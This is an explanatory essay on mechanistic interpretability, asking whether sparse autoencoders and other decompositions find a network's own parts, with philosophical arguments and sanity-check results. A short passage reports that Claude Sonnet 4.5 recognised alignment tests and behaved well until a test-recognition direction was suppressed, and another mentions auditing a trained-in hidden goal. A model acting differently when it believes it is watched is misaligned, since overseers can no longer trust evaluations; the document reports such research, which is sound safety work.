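# Do interpretability decompositions reveal real structure inside neural networks?

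## What does it mean to decompose a neural network?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal computation produces its outputs. Developers choose a network's architecture, training data and training procedure, but they don't directly choose the computation that results from training. That computation is encoded in millions or billions of weights, which nobody can interpret just by looking at them. Researchers therefore try to break the network into parts, hoping that each part is simple enough to understand alone and that the parts together account for the whole. A decomposition is a description of a network's activations, weights or computation as a combination of simpler parts.

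Several methods can produce such a description of almost any network. It is much harder to tell whether the parts belong to the network's own organisation or come from the method and its input data.

### Activations and neurons

A neural network processes its input in layers. Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry a long list of numbers for each token from one layer to the next. The list that a layer produces for a given input is its activation. This list is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry. There may be a few hundred dimensions in a toy model and many thousands in a large one. Within each layer, attention heads move information between token positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each position separately. Both add their results to a running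 total, the residual stream, from which later layers take their input.

Neurons, the individual units inside the MLPs, are the obvious candidates for a network's parts. Some are easy to understand. For example, certain neurons in image-recognition networks fire on curves and little else. Such neurons seem to be rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and learning that it is active tells them very little. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) explains that attention heads and whole layers are poor units too.

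There is little reason to expect individual coordinates of the residual stream to mean anything. If we apply any invertible linear map to the vectors there and undo it in the weights that come next, the network computes the same function, but the coordinates hold different numbers. This doesn't work inside an MLP, because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives the neurons a special status. Even so, some MLP neurons are polysemantic.

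### Directions and superposition

If single neurons are the wrong unit, directions may be the right one. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and the strength of the concept is how far the activation extends along that direction. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words: taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" lands near "queen". On this picture an activation $x$ is a weighted sum,

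$$x \approx \sum_i \alpha_i d_i,$$

where each $d_i$ is the direction of one feature and $\alpha_i$ is its strength on the input at hand. A feature here means a part that the network itself is supposed to represent or compute with. (Whether every concept works this way, or only some, is a matter of dispute.)

A space with $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks store more features than they have dimensions by using these almost perpendicular directions, which overlap a little.

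Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. They trained very small networks to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. The drawback is interference, because one active feature looks like a slight activation of its neighbours. When features are rarely active together, the benefit of storing more of them outweighs this interference.

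Superposition could explain polysemantic neurons, because a network with more features than neurons has to use each neuron for several features. But polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, as a small calculation by Bricken and colleagues shows. Suppose a network has a single on/off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires on A alone, the network predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, even though nothing is in superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still classes superposition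 in large language models as a hypothesis.

### The sparse autoencoder

If features are directions, there are more of them than dimensions, and only a few are active at once, then finding them is a case of sparse dictionary learning, an older problem from signal processing. Interpretability researchers usually approach it with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of the network under study. They run the language model over a large body of text, record the activation $x$ at one chosen place in the model for each token, and train the SAE to rebuild $x$ from a few pieces.

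The encoder turns the activation into a longer list of numbers:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}).$$

If $x$ has $n$ entries, $f(x)$ has $m$ of them, where $m$ is the dictionary size and is usually several times larger than $n$. The function ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each of the $m$ units is a latent, and a latent is active on an input when its value $f_i(x)$ is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a sum of directions $d_i$, one for each latent:

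$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Training adjusts all of these weights to make the following loss small, on average over the recorded activations:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i \rVert.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages having many latents active, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between low error and few active latents. This form of the penalty comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). Without the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$, training could shrink every $f_i$ and lengthen every $d_i$ to match, which would lower the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged. Other versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latents on each input.

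The researcher chooses both $m$ and $\lambda$, and the network doesn't determine either. The loss also has no term for what later layers do with $x$. Bricken and colleagues considered this an advantage, because a latent's effects on later layers could then serve as a separate check on it. They also deliberately chose a fairly weak algorithm. Exact sparse recovery is computationally intractable in general, so a network is certainly not doing it internally, and a stronger method might extract features from the activations that the network itself can't use.

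Much of the literature calls the latents "features" too, which obscures the question of whether a learned latent matches anything the network computes with.

### The hope for a complete list

Motivated by safety, Elhage and colleagues hoped in 2022 for a method that could "identify and enumerate over all features" of a model. No finite set of behavioural tests can show that a model will never deceive people. With a complete list of its features, one could at least begin to argue that the model lacks certain kinds of internal mechanisms.

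The SAE work of 2023 made the hope look more practical. Bricken and colleagues took a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, collected 8 billion activations, and trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents. One latent fired on Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron was as specific to Arabic script; the closest match fired on a mixture of non-English languages.

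Larger dictionaries gave finer distinctions. A dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text), a dictionary of 4,096 had three, and a dictionary of 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that this splitting reflected an idealised set of "true features", which the method would return if the dictionary could be arbitrarily large. They left open whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact.

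In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, with dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Some latents were very specific. One fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and on pictures of it, although the SAE had trained only on text. But about 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were still orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, and that finding the rest the same way would take more computing power than training the model had. They also wondered whether it was right to think in terms of "all the features".

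That hope has since weakened. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, argued that larger dictionaries were unlikely to converge on one correct list. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explained why his team at Google DeepMind had moved from seeking complete understanding to narrower, testable goals. However, the essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that full understanding is still worth pursuing.

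### Other ways to take a network apart

An SAE decomposes a layer's activations at one moment, while a circuit decomposes the computation. To find a circuit, researchers draw the network as a graph, with components as nodes and information flow as edges, and look for a small subgraph that carries out a particular behaviour. The best-known example is the induction circuit, in which attention heads work together to continue a repeated pattern. If the text contains A B C and later A B, the circuit raises the probability of C. The nodes can be whole attention heads or SAE latents. If they are latents, any doubt about them also applies to the circuit.

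Another approach starts with a guess about the algorithm a network might be following. The researcher then looks for internal states that match the algorithm's steps. Sharkey and colleagues describe this general strategy of proposing concepts first and then searching for matching components. The resulting decomposition contains only what the researcher thought to look for. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the researcher guesses that it adds the first two and then the third. The researcher looks for a part of the activation that holds the intermediate sum. To test a candidate, they run the network on 1 + 2 + 5 and on 4 + 3 + 6, and copy the candidate part from the second run into the first. If the guess is right, the first run should now output 12, which is 7 + 5 and the answer to neither original problem. Barez and colleagues recommend supervised tools of this kind, such as distributed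 alignment search, when the researcher already knows which concept matters.

Researchers can also decompose a network's weights instead of its activations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple (rank-one) matrices. Almost any matrix can be split this way in infinitely many ways, so they add conditions: the network should need only a few of the pieces on any given input, and removing any combination of the others should leave its output nearly unchanged. They did this for a language model with 67 million parameters, and *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) applies a related method to Qwen-3-8B, which is more than a hundred times that size. Bushnaq and colleagues regard pieces that meet all their conditions as strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms, though they add in a footnote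 that this requires accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

### One activation, two descriptions

A very small example is enough to show why any of this is in doubt. Take three arrows of length 1 in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another:

$$a = (1,\,0), \qquad b = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad c = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

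This is superposition in miniature, three directions in two dimensions. Now add the first two:

$$a + b = \left(\tfrac{1}{2},\, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right) = e.$$

The result $e$ also has length 1, and it points at 60 degrees, halfway between $a$ and $b$. Suppose that a layer's activation on some input is exactly this vector. A dictionary containing $a$, $b$ and $c$ rebuilds it with two active latents, $a$ and $b$, each at strength 1. A dictionary that contains $e$ as well can rebuild it with one. The reconstruction error is zero both times. (If negative strengths were allowed, even the original three arrows would give two answers, because $e = -c$. The ReLU in the encoder rules that one out.)

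For example, let $a$ stand for "blue" and $b$ for "square". One network might detect colour and shape separately and add the results. Another might have a single detector for blue squares that writes $e$ directly. Both networks produce the same activation when shown a blue square.

More data would help only partly. A blue circle or a red square could show that $a$ and $b$ also occur separately, and a dictionary with $e$ alone would then fail. But a dictionary with all four arrows would still rebuild everything that the dictionary of three can, and it would get a better score, because the sparsity penalty on a blue square falls from $2\lambda$ to $\lambda$. Leask and colleagues describe the same effect with three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough if two are active for each object, while nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active at a time. If the dictionary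 has room for nine, using them gives a lower penalty, even if the network keeps colour and shape strictly separate. So exact reconstruction, on any number of inputs, doesn't determine which parts are there.

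## What would it mean for a part to be real?

We can't use exact reconstruction to identify which parts a network has, so something else would have to make a part real. People who work on interpretability disagree about what that is, and they fall roughly into two camps. Realists think there is a fact about which parts a network is organised into, and that a decomposition can get it right or wrong. Pragmatists judge a decomposition by what it lets us predict, control or do. Both camps contain several positions, and a finding that refutes one position may not affect a similar one.

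### The strong feature hypothesis

The strongest realist position is that a network does all its computation with directions that each have one meaning a person can understand. Hardly anyone has defended it in those words, but the plan to list all of a model's features and check that they are safe seems to depend on it. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, called this position the strong feature hypothesis in 2024 and argued against it, although much of his own work was on SAEs.

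Smith distinguished three claims that people often treat as one. The weak linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent some things as directions. The strong linear representation hypothesis is that they represent everything that way, so any mechanism in the network consists of operations on directions. The monosemanticity assumption is that each direction stands for one thing, which people can understand without looking at the rest of the network. The strong feature hypothesis combines the strong linear representation hypothesis with monosemanticity. If it is true, a large enough catalogue of directions describes the network completely.

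Smith thought the evidence for the weak hypothesis was good, because researchers have found many directions that behave as it predicts. But however many such examples they find, networks could also be doing many other things.

The strong linear hypothesis could also be true without monosemanticity. Suppose a network repeats some step several times and keeps count, like a loop counter in a program. The counter could well be a direction with a simple job, but it wouldn't correspond to anything in the input or output text. Researchers usually interpret an SAE latent by reading the passages on which it is most active. Here that probably wouldn't work, because they would first have to understand the procedure. Smith met a milder version of this problem while studying how small models handle relative clauses. Some latents seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but their strongest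 activations over the whole dataset suggested something more specific. He concluded that the meaning of a part is its use in the network, and that this use need not be the same everywhere.

Smith's objection to the strong linear hypothesis comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system's knowledge can be tacit, with no part that represents what the system knows. A chess player working out where a knight can go might consult an inner statement of the rule, but then something has to read and apply that statement. If that took another inner statement, the regress would never end, so at some point the system must simply behave in the right way without consulting anything. Smith's other example was AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. If it chooses move A over move B because a search 200 moves deep came out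 better for A, there may be no part of it that represents the reason.

The same could be true of goals. An animal can pursue reproductive success very effectively through many separate habits, although nothing inside the animal represents that goal. If a language model were deceptive in this way, a complete list of its features would contain no feature for deception.

The regress argument is strong against the idea that a list of directions could be a complete description, because the list leaves out how the network gets from one direction to the next. It is weaker against the claim that all of the network's *variables* are directions. A defender could accept that the rules are tacit in the weights and still hold that they take directions as input and give directions as output. The AlphaZero example adds little to the case against this claim, since AlphaZero's search runs in ordinary code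 outside the neural network. Smith said he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights, and he offered the example only to show that tacit computation exists.

If there were a fixed set of true directions, we would expect SAEs to show some sign of it, perhaps a sudden change in the scaling curves once the dictionary was big enough to hold them all. Smith knew of no such sign, even in toy models. A mechanism that clearly does something, but that nobody can usefully describe in terms of single directions, would count against the hypothesis. Researchers have found representations that need more than one dimension, which rules out the simplest version. A defender can always broaden "feature" to include planes and other shapes, but the hypothesis then predicts less with each shape they allow.

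Smith later thought the title of his essay, *The "Strong" Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, was too cautious and that "is wrong" would have been better. He had come to believe that the regress was probably fatal to every version of the hypothesis that included monosemanticity. He thought a version that treats directions as the network's basic variables and leaves their meaning open was easier to defend, though he was still sceptical of it.

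### Explanations already in the network

A realist can drop the claim that a network's real parts are directions and still believe that there is something definite to discover. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) do this in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, with what they call the Explanatory View. They argue that a network that generalises to new inputs must have picked up some of the structure in its training data, and that its internal steps already amount to an explanation of its output. They reject an older picture in which a trained network is like an oracle, whose answers we believe, if at all, because of its track record. Researchers can try to extract the network's explanation, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ur-explanation. They define it as the idealised explanation of a model's behaviour on some range of inputs, in terms of the internal structures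 that the model has learned. They don't assume that these structures are directions.

This lets them say what it takes for a researcher's explanation to be right. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate values $s_i$ it implies at each layer $i$ also closely match the model's actual activations $x_i$. In the earlier example of a network that adds three numbers, "add the first two, then the third" and "add the last two, then the first" give the same answer for every input, so no test of outputs can distinguish them. But if the network computes the sum of the first two along the way, only "add the first two, then the third" is explanatorily faithful.

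Ayonrinde and Jaburi also adopt three conditions for saying that a pattern of activation represents some property. The pattern must carry information about the property. The model must use this information, so that removing it makes the model perform worse. Finally, the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. If researchers copy the pattern into the model's activations while it processes an input that lacks the property, the model should become more likely to treat the input as having it.

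So the Explanatory View does have empirical consequences. It gains support whenever an explanation predicts a model's activations layer after layer, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that a well-known account of how a small network does modular arithmetic meets this standard. They admit that other explanations do less well, and that a model's performance changes noticeably when researchers substitute these for part of its computation. If even the best explanations of large models kept failing in this way, there would be little reason to think that the models contained a compact explanation at all. (Concepts that no human can grasp would be a different sort of problem. The ur-explanation would exist, but we couldn't use it.)

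Ayonrinde and Jaburi also claim that a model's ur-explanation is unique. If it isn't, researchers who try to match "the" ur-explanation have no single target. But their argument doesn't establish uniqueness. They reason that it would be a miracle if a network predicted so well without capturing some of the true structure of the world, and another miracle if a researcher's explanation predicted the network's activations so well without resembling the ur-explanation. They then include uniqueness among their conclusions without a separate argument for it. Even if we grant the earlier steps, an explanation's success shows at most that it is roughly right, and a quite different explanation might succeed equally well.

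The definition of explanatory faithfulness can't supply the missing step either. In the blue square example, the activation is both the sum of "blue" and "square" and a single "blue square" direction, so an explanation with two parts and one with a single part predict the same vector at that layer. If their predictions also match at every other layer, both explanations are perfectly faithful, even though their parts differ.

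Ayonrinde and Jaburi also discuss a trivial explanation, a complete record of the network's arithmetic on a given input. This record matches every layer, but they set it aside because a good explanation should be concise and illuminating. They also hold that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and purpose, and on the precision that purpose requires. It is hard to see how an *idealised* explanation could avoid this dependence. One could reply that the ur-explanation is fixed inside the network and only our accounts of it vary, but one would then have to say what fixes it without mentioning what people find illuminating.

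### Real patterns

Philosophers have long had a similar argument about whether beliefs are real. We predict one another's behaviour remarkably well by assuming that people believe and want things. Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs are real only if they correspond to structures in the brain. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defended a milder realism, in which a pattern can be real even if no single structure corresponds to it.

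Dennett's test for a real pattern is compression. A picture made of 10 rows of 90 dots, which form five black bars with some dots flipped at random, takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. A short message meaning "five bars", followed by a list of exceptions, may take fewer bits. The list takes about 70 bits if 9 dots are wrong and about 725 if 225 are wrong, which is still a saving. If each dot has an even chance of being wrong, this method saves no bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot one, "whether or not anyone can concoct it", so a pattern can exist without anyone noticing it.

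His example of the Game of Life is a better analogy for neural networks. The game is a grid of cells, each on or off, that changes in steps. If exactly two of a cell's eight neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the cell is on at the next step. Otherwise it is off. These rules are the whole physics of the game, and anyone with enough patience can use them to calculate its future exactly.

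In Conway's Game of Life, an arrangement of five cells called the glider reappears every four steps, shifted one cell diagonally. No cell moves, but people who study the game talk about gliders that travel and "eaters" that swallow them. This lets them predict what a large configuration will do without calculating every cell, though the prediction can be wrong because stray debris can break a glider. In principle, they could build a computer out of such pieces and program it to play chess. Someone who knew that could guess its next move by thinking about chess, instead of following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps.

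On this view, beliefs are real, and so are gliders, even though the rule of the game doesn't mention them. The same reasoning would apply to the parts of a network. Features don't have to be labelled in the weights. They are real patterns in the network's computation if thinking in terms of them makes that computation far easier to predict. These patterns may result from many small details that add up to roughly the right behaviour, which is the idea of tacit knowledge again.

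Dennett accepted that two people can find different real patterns in the same data. In his example, Jones uses a simple pattern and tolerates many errors. Brown uses a more complicated one, which predicts some of what Jones treats as noise but takes more work to use. If they bet on what comes next, both can get rich, and there may be no ground for calling one right and the other wrong. A small SAE dictionary and a large one might be related in the same way. If so, one would expect latents to split in larger dictionaries, even though this splitting is awkward for the strong feature hypothesis.

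The drawback is that any description that saves a few bits will pass, and the test doesn't specify which data to compress. A dictionary may capture a real pattern in a layer's activations that comes more from the input text than from anything the network computes. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes the stricter criterion that a short program should be enough to compute the interpretation that maps the physical system onto the pattern. Without a limit like this, an elaborate interpretation could supply most of the pattern. For a neural network, this criterion would count against any part that researchers can find only with a very complicated decoder.

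In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a reply to commentaries on their earlier article, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) maintain that linguistic theory describes real patterns in both people and language models, even if neither contains a circuit dedicated to any given rule. Two of the commentators, Nefdt and Ladyman, asked whether these patterns are in the language or in the head. They also suspected that the analogy with the Game of Life was backwards, because simple rules produce complicated patterns in the game, whereas in language a messy mechanism underlies a tidy theory. Futrell and Mahowald answer that beliefs are a better comparison than gliders, the patterns that move across the game's grid. You have presumably believed for years that the moon is not made of cheese, but it's unlikely that anything in your head has corresponded to that belief all along.

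Another commentator, Millière, liked the idea of real patterns but thought that Futrell and Mahowald underrated mechanistic interpretability, which might show exactly which algorithm a model uses. Futrell and Mahowald share some of his enthusiasm, but they expect the answers to be less clear-cut, partly because a flexible enough method can find structure that isn't there.

They do care about evidence from inside the network. For example, they cite interventions that revealed structure shared between related grammatical constructions, which suggests that the pattern extends into the mechanism. But the absence of such structure wouldn't count for much against their view, because they think a pattern can be real without matching any single mechanism. Their view would fail if grammatical theory stopped being a compact guide to what models do with new sentences, because the pattern would no longer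 exist.

### No correct description apart from a purpose

Pluralists go further and deny that any decomposition is privileged. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) criticise the assumption of a "One True Decomposition". Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is correct, and the level that matters depends on what they want to explain. Williams and colleagues say that feature splitting looks like a problem only to people who assume a single ground truth. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and they expect different purposes to call for different decompositions.

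Organs consist of cells, so a realist can believe in both. Rival decompositions of the same layer don't always fit together like that, which makes the comparison with biology weaker than it looks. It seems odd to say that our purposes determine whether a network has separate detectors for blue and square or a single detector for blue squares. Pluralism about levels doesn't settle what to say when two descriptions at the same level conflict.

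*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) puts the pragmatist position in mathematical form. There is no single correct explanation of a network, on this account, because researchers have to make three choices first: a distribution $\mu$ over the questions $q$ that they want to ask about the network $N$, a class $\mathcal{E}$ of explanations that they will consider, and a measure $D$ of how wrong an answer is. The best explanation is then the $e$ in $\mathcal{E}$ with the lowest average error,

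$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[\,D\big(q(N),\, S_e(q)\big)\right],$$

where $q(N)$ is the true answer and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that follows from $e$. For instance, the questions might be about what the network outputs when researchers disable everything outside a given circuit, and the candidate explanations might be all the possible circuits.

The researcher makes these choices, but once they are made, which explanation does best is an objective matter. If several tie, researchers should report all of them. This pragmatism keeps a good deal of realism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly leaves room for realists, but notes that anyone who wants to recover a network's true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. High error for every candidate would show that the whole class $\mathcal{E}$ is inadequate, so researchers can test even a claim like "the network's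 features are linear" for a given set of questions.

Pragmatism can also be just a research strategy, with no view about what is real. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explained its change of direction in December 2025, is mostly of this kind. The team recommends "proxy tasks", measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for some goal that matters. It had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and felt it had learned little from improving their reconstruction and sparsity scores. It learned more from proxy tasks, such as testing its prediction that classifiers built on SAE latents would work better on unfamiliar data, which they mostly didn't.

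In another of its examples, Anthropic ran alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and unexpectedly found no misaligned behaviour. The model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple method.

None of this implies that networks lack parts of their own. The team says it can't rule out more ambitious goals, and it still values SAEs for finding things nobody thought to look for. But the classifier result is some evidence against realism, because if SAE latents were the units in which a network generalises, we would expect classifiers built from them to generalise well. The evidence is weak, since the network might have such units and SAEs might be bad at finding them.

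The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to the strategy on the grounds that if interpretability methods have to compete with methods that ignore a model's internals, the work that survives will be what beat the baseline rather than what produced understanding. The DeepMind team answers that a proxy task can test understanding directly. In one such exercise, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and other researchers who didn't know what it was tried to discover it.

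### Where the disagreement matters

Some of this dispute is only about words. A realist and a pragmatist watching a glider in the Game of Life agree about every cell at every step, and they expect the same next steps whether or not they call the glider real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who are realists, think the best explanation depends on the interpreter, while *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a pragmatist paper, allows for an objective answer once the task is fixed. For a given network and set of questions, it matters on both views whether an explanation predicts what happens inside the network when someone intervenes on it.

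Views about what makes a part real differ more when two incompatible decompositions do equally well. People who believe in one ground truth will look for an experiment that breaks the tie. Williams and colleagues could keep both decompositions and use whichever suits the purpose. If no question in $\mu$ separates the two, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the tie as the result.

Whether a decomposition is only useful or also matches the network's own organisation matters most for behaviour that nobody has thought to test. Success on a list of tasks gives us reason to use the decomposition on those tasks and similar ones, but we would have some reason to trust it on less familiar behaviour if it also matched the network's organisation. Certifying a model by going through its features requires this stronger kind of realism, and also requires the model's dangerous dispositions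 to be explicit rather than tacit. Anthropic's researchers did not need either condition to hold in order to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising some of its tests.

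## Does predictive success show that the parts are the network's own?

The best general argument for believing in a decomposition that predicts well comes from the philosophy of science. Nobody has seen an electron with the naked eye, but physicists who assume that electrons exist make accurate predictions about things they haven't yet observed. Hilary Putnam argued that this success would be a miracle if their theories were badly wrong. This no-miracles argument concludes that our best theories are approximately true and that the things they mention exist.

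Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this argument first to a network and then to a researcher's explanation of the network. They think that if the explanation predicts the network's activations very well at every layer, and interventions confirm that those activations represent something, then we have good reason to believe that the explanation's parts roughly match the network's own, and so to be realists about features.

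The strength of this argument depends on how often a wrong explanation would do equally well. Let $R$ be the hypothesis that the parts are the network's own, and $S$ the fact that they predict successfully. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{P(R \mid S)}{P(\neg R \mid S)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(\neg R)} \times \frac{P(S \mid R)}{P(S \mid \neg R)}.$$

Saying that the success would be a miracle if the parts weren't real means that $P(S \mid \neg R)$ is tiny. Suppose that real parts pass some test 90% of the time. Passing then multiplies the odds in favour of $R$ by 90 if unreal parts pass 1% of the time, but by only 1.5 if they pass 60% of the time.

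Interpretability researchers can compare a method's results with those from a null model, a system they know lacks the structure they are looking for. They can run the same method with random parts, or on a network with random weights. Physicists can't make a similar comparison for electrons, because they can't build a universe without them.

### What the scores measure

Explained variance compares an SAE's reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

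$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert^2}.$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that is no better than the average scores 0.

Loss recovered measures how well the language model still works when the reconstructions replace its activations. Let $L$ be the model's normal loss in predicting the next token, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ its loss with the reconstructions at one layer, and $L_0$ its loss with zeros there instead. Then

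$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L}{L_0 - L}.$$

For example, if the three losses are 3.0, 3.5 and 8.0, the SAE recovers 90% of the loss.

Automated interpretability scores measure how well a short description of a latent predicts when the latent is active. One language model is given the passages that activate the latent most and writes a description, such as "sentiment terms". A second model uses this description to predict which of a set of other passages activate the latent.

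Sparse probing tests whether one or a few latents can track a known concept, such as the language of a text. Researchers pick the latent or latents whose average activity differs most between texts with and without the concept, then train a simple classifier on them and measure the classifier's accuracy.

Not all of these scores measure success at *novel* prediction, which is what Putnam's no-miracles argument is about. An SAE is trained to reduce reconstruction error, so high explained variance mostly means that the training worked. Sparse probing comes closer, because the SAE is trained without the labels.

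### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of an SAE's score depends on what it learns. Their Frozen Decoder baseline keeps the decoder's directions fixed at random values, so training changes only the encoder. The Frozen Encoder keeps the encoder's weights fixed at random values, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder. In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, the decoder's directions start out random and can move only as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which allows a turn of up to about 37 degrees.

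They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on activations from two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens and dictionaries of 73,728 and 131,072 latents. They also included a causal editing test. For example, if researchers copy latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that people in Paris speak French.

The best baseline on each test came close to full training. It scored 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But these numbers don't all come from the same baseline. The results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 160 active latents per token, were as follows:

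| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The Frozen Decoder nearly matches full training on probing with one latent but falls far behind on explained variance and editing. Among the baselines, only the Soft-Frozen Decoder matches full training on editing, and its directions could turn by up to 37 degrees during training.

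A latent that turns 37 degrees can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature. Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions, so two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction of length 1 that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction still has a perpendicular component of length 0.6, and training can point that component almost directly at a feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has a chance of less than $10^{-315}$ of lying within the permitted range of even one latent, which rules out a close match but not a partial one.

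The results with tighter limits suggest that partial matches matter for editing. The editing score was 0.73 with a minimum cosine of 0.8, 0.71 with 0.9 and 0.68 with 0.95. It fell to 0.56 when random directions of the same kind were held fixed. Probing with one latent showed no such trend, and its score stayed between 0.64 and 0.67.

So the probing result is more damaging. Korznikov and colleagues think the size of the dictionary explains it, because among tens of thousands of latents, some will track any given concept by chance, and the test selects the best one. The activations also come from a trained model, so if the model has already separated French text from English text, many random directions will pick up some of the difference.

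On the other layers studied, the editing test provides little evidence either way. At layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, one version of the Frozen Decoder failed completely, with an explained variance of 0 and probing accuracy at chance. It still scored 0.49 on editing, while a fully trained SAE scored 0.53. The score is the average of how often the edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts unchanged, so an edit that does nothing can score about 0.5.

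Full training usually performed better. Over three runs with different random seeds, its advantage was significant in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that there is no difference. The interpretability score of 0.87 is for the Soft-Frozen Decoder. Only about 30% of the Frozen Encoder's latents scored above 0.7.

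A defender of SAEs could object that features correspond to groups of latents rather than single ones. Korznikov and colleagues reply that people label and steer latents individually, and that the best baseline is only 3% to 8% behind even when the probe uses five latents. However, in five of their six comparisons, this gap was larger with five latents than with a single latent, which gives the objection some support.

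### Transformers with random weights

Another control is to randomise the network and keep the SAE as it is. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that the two controls test different explanations for a good score. Randomising the SAE's parts tests whether the learned directions matter, and randomising the network tests whether the score depends on anything the network learned.

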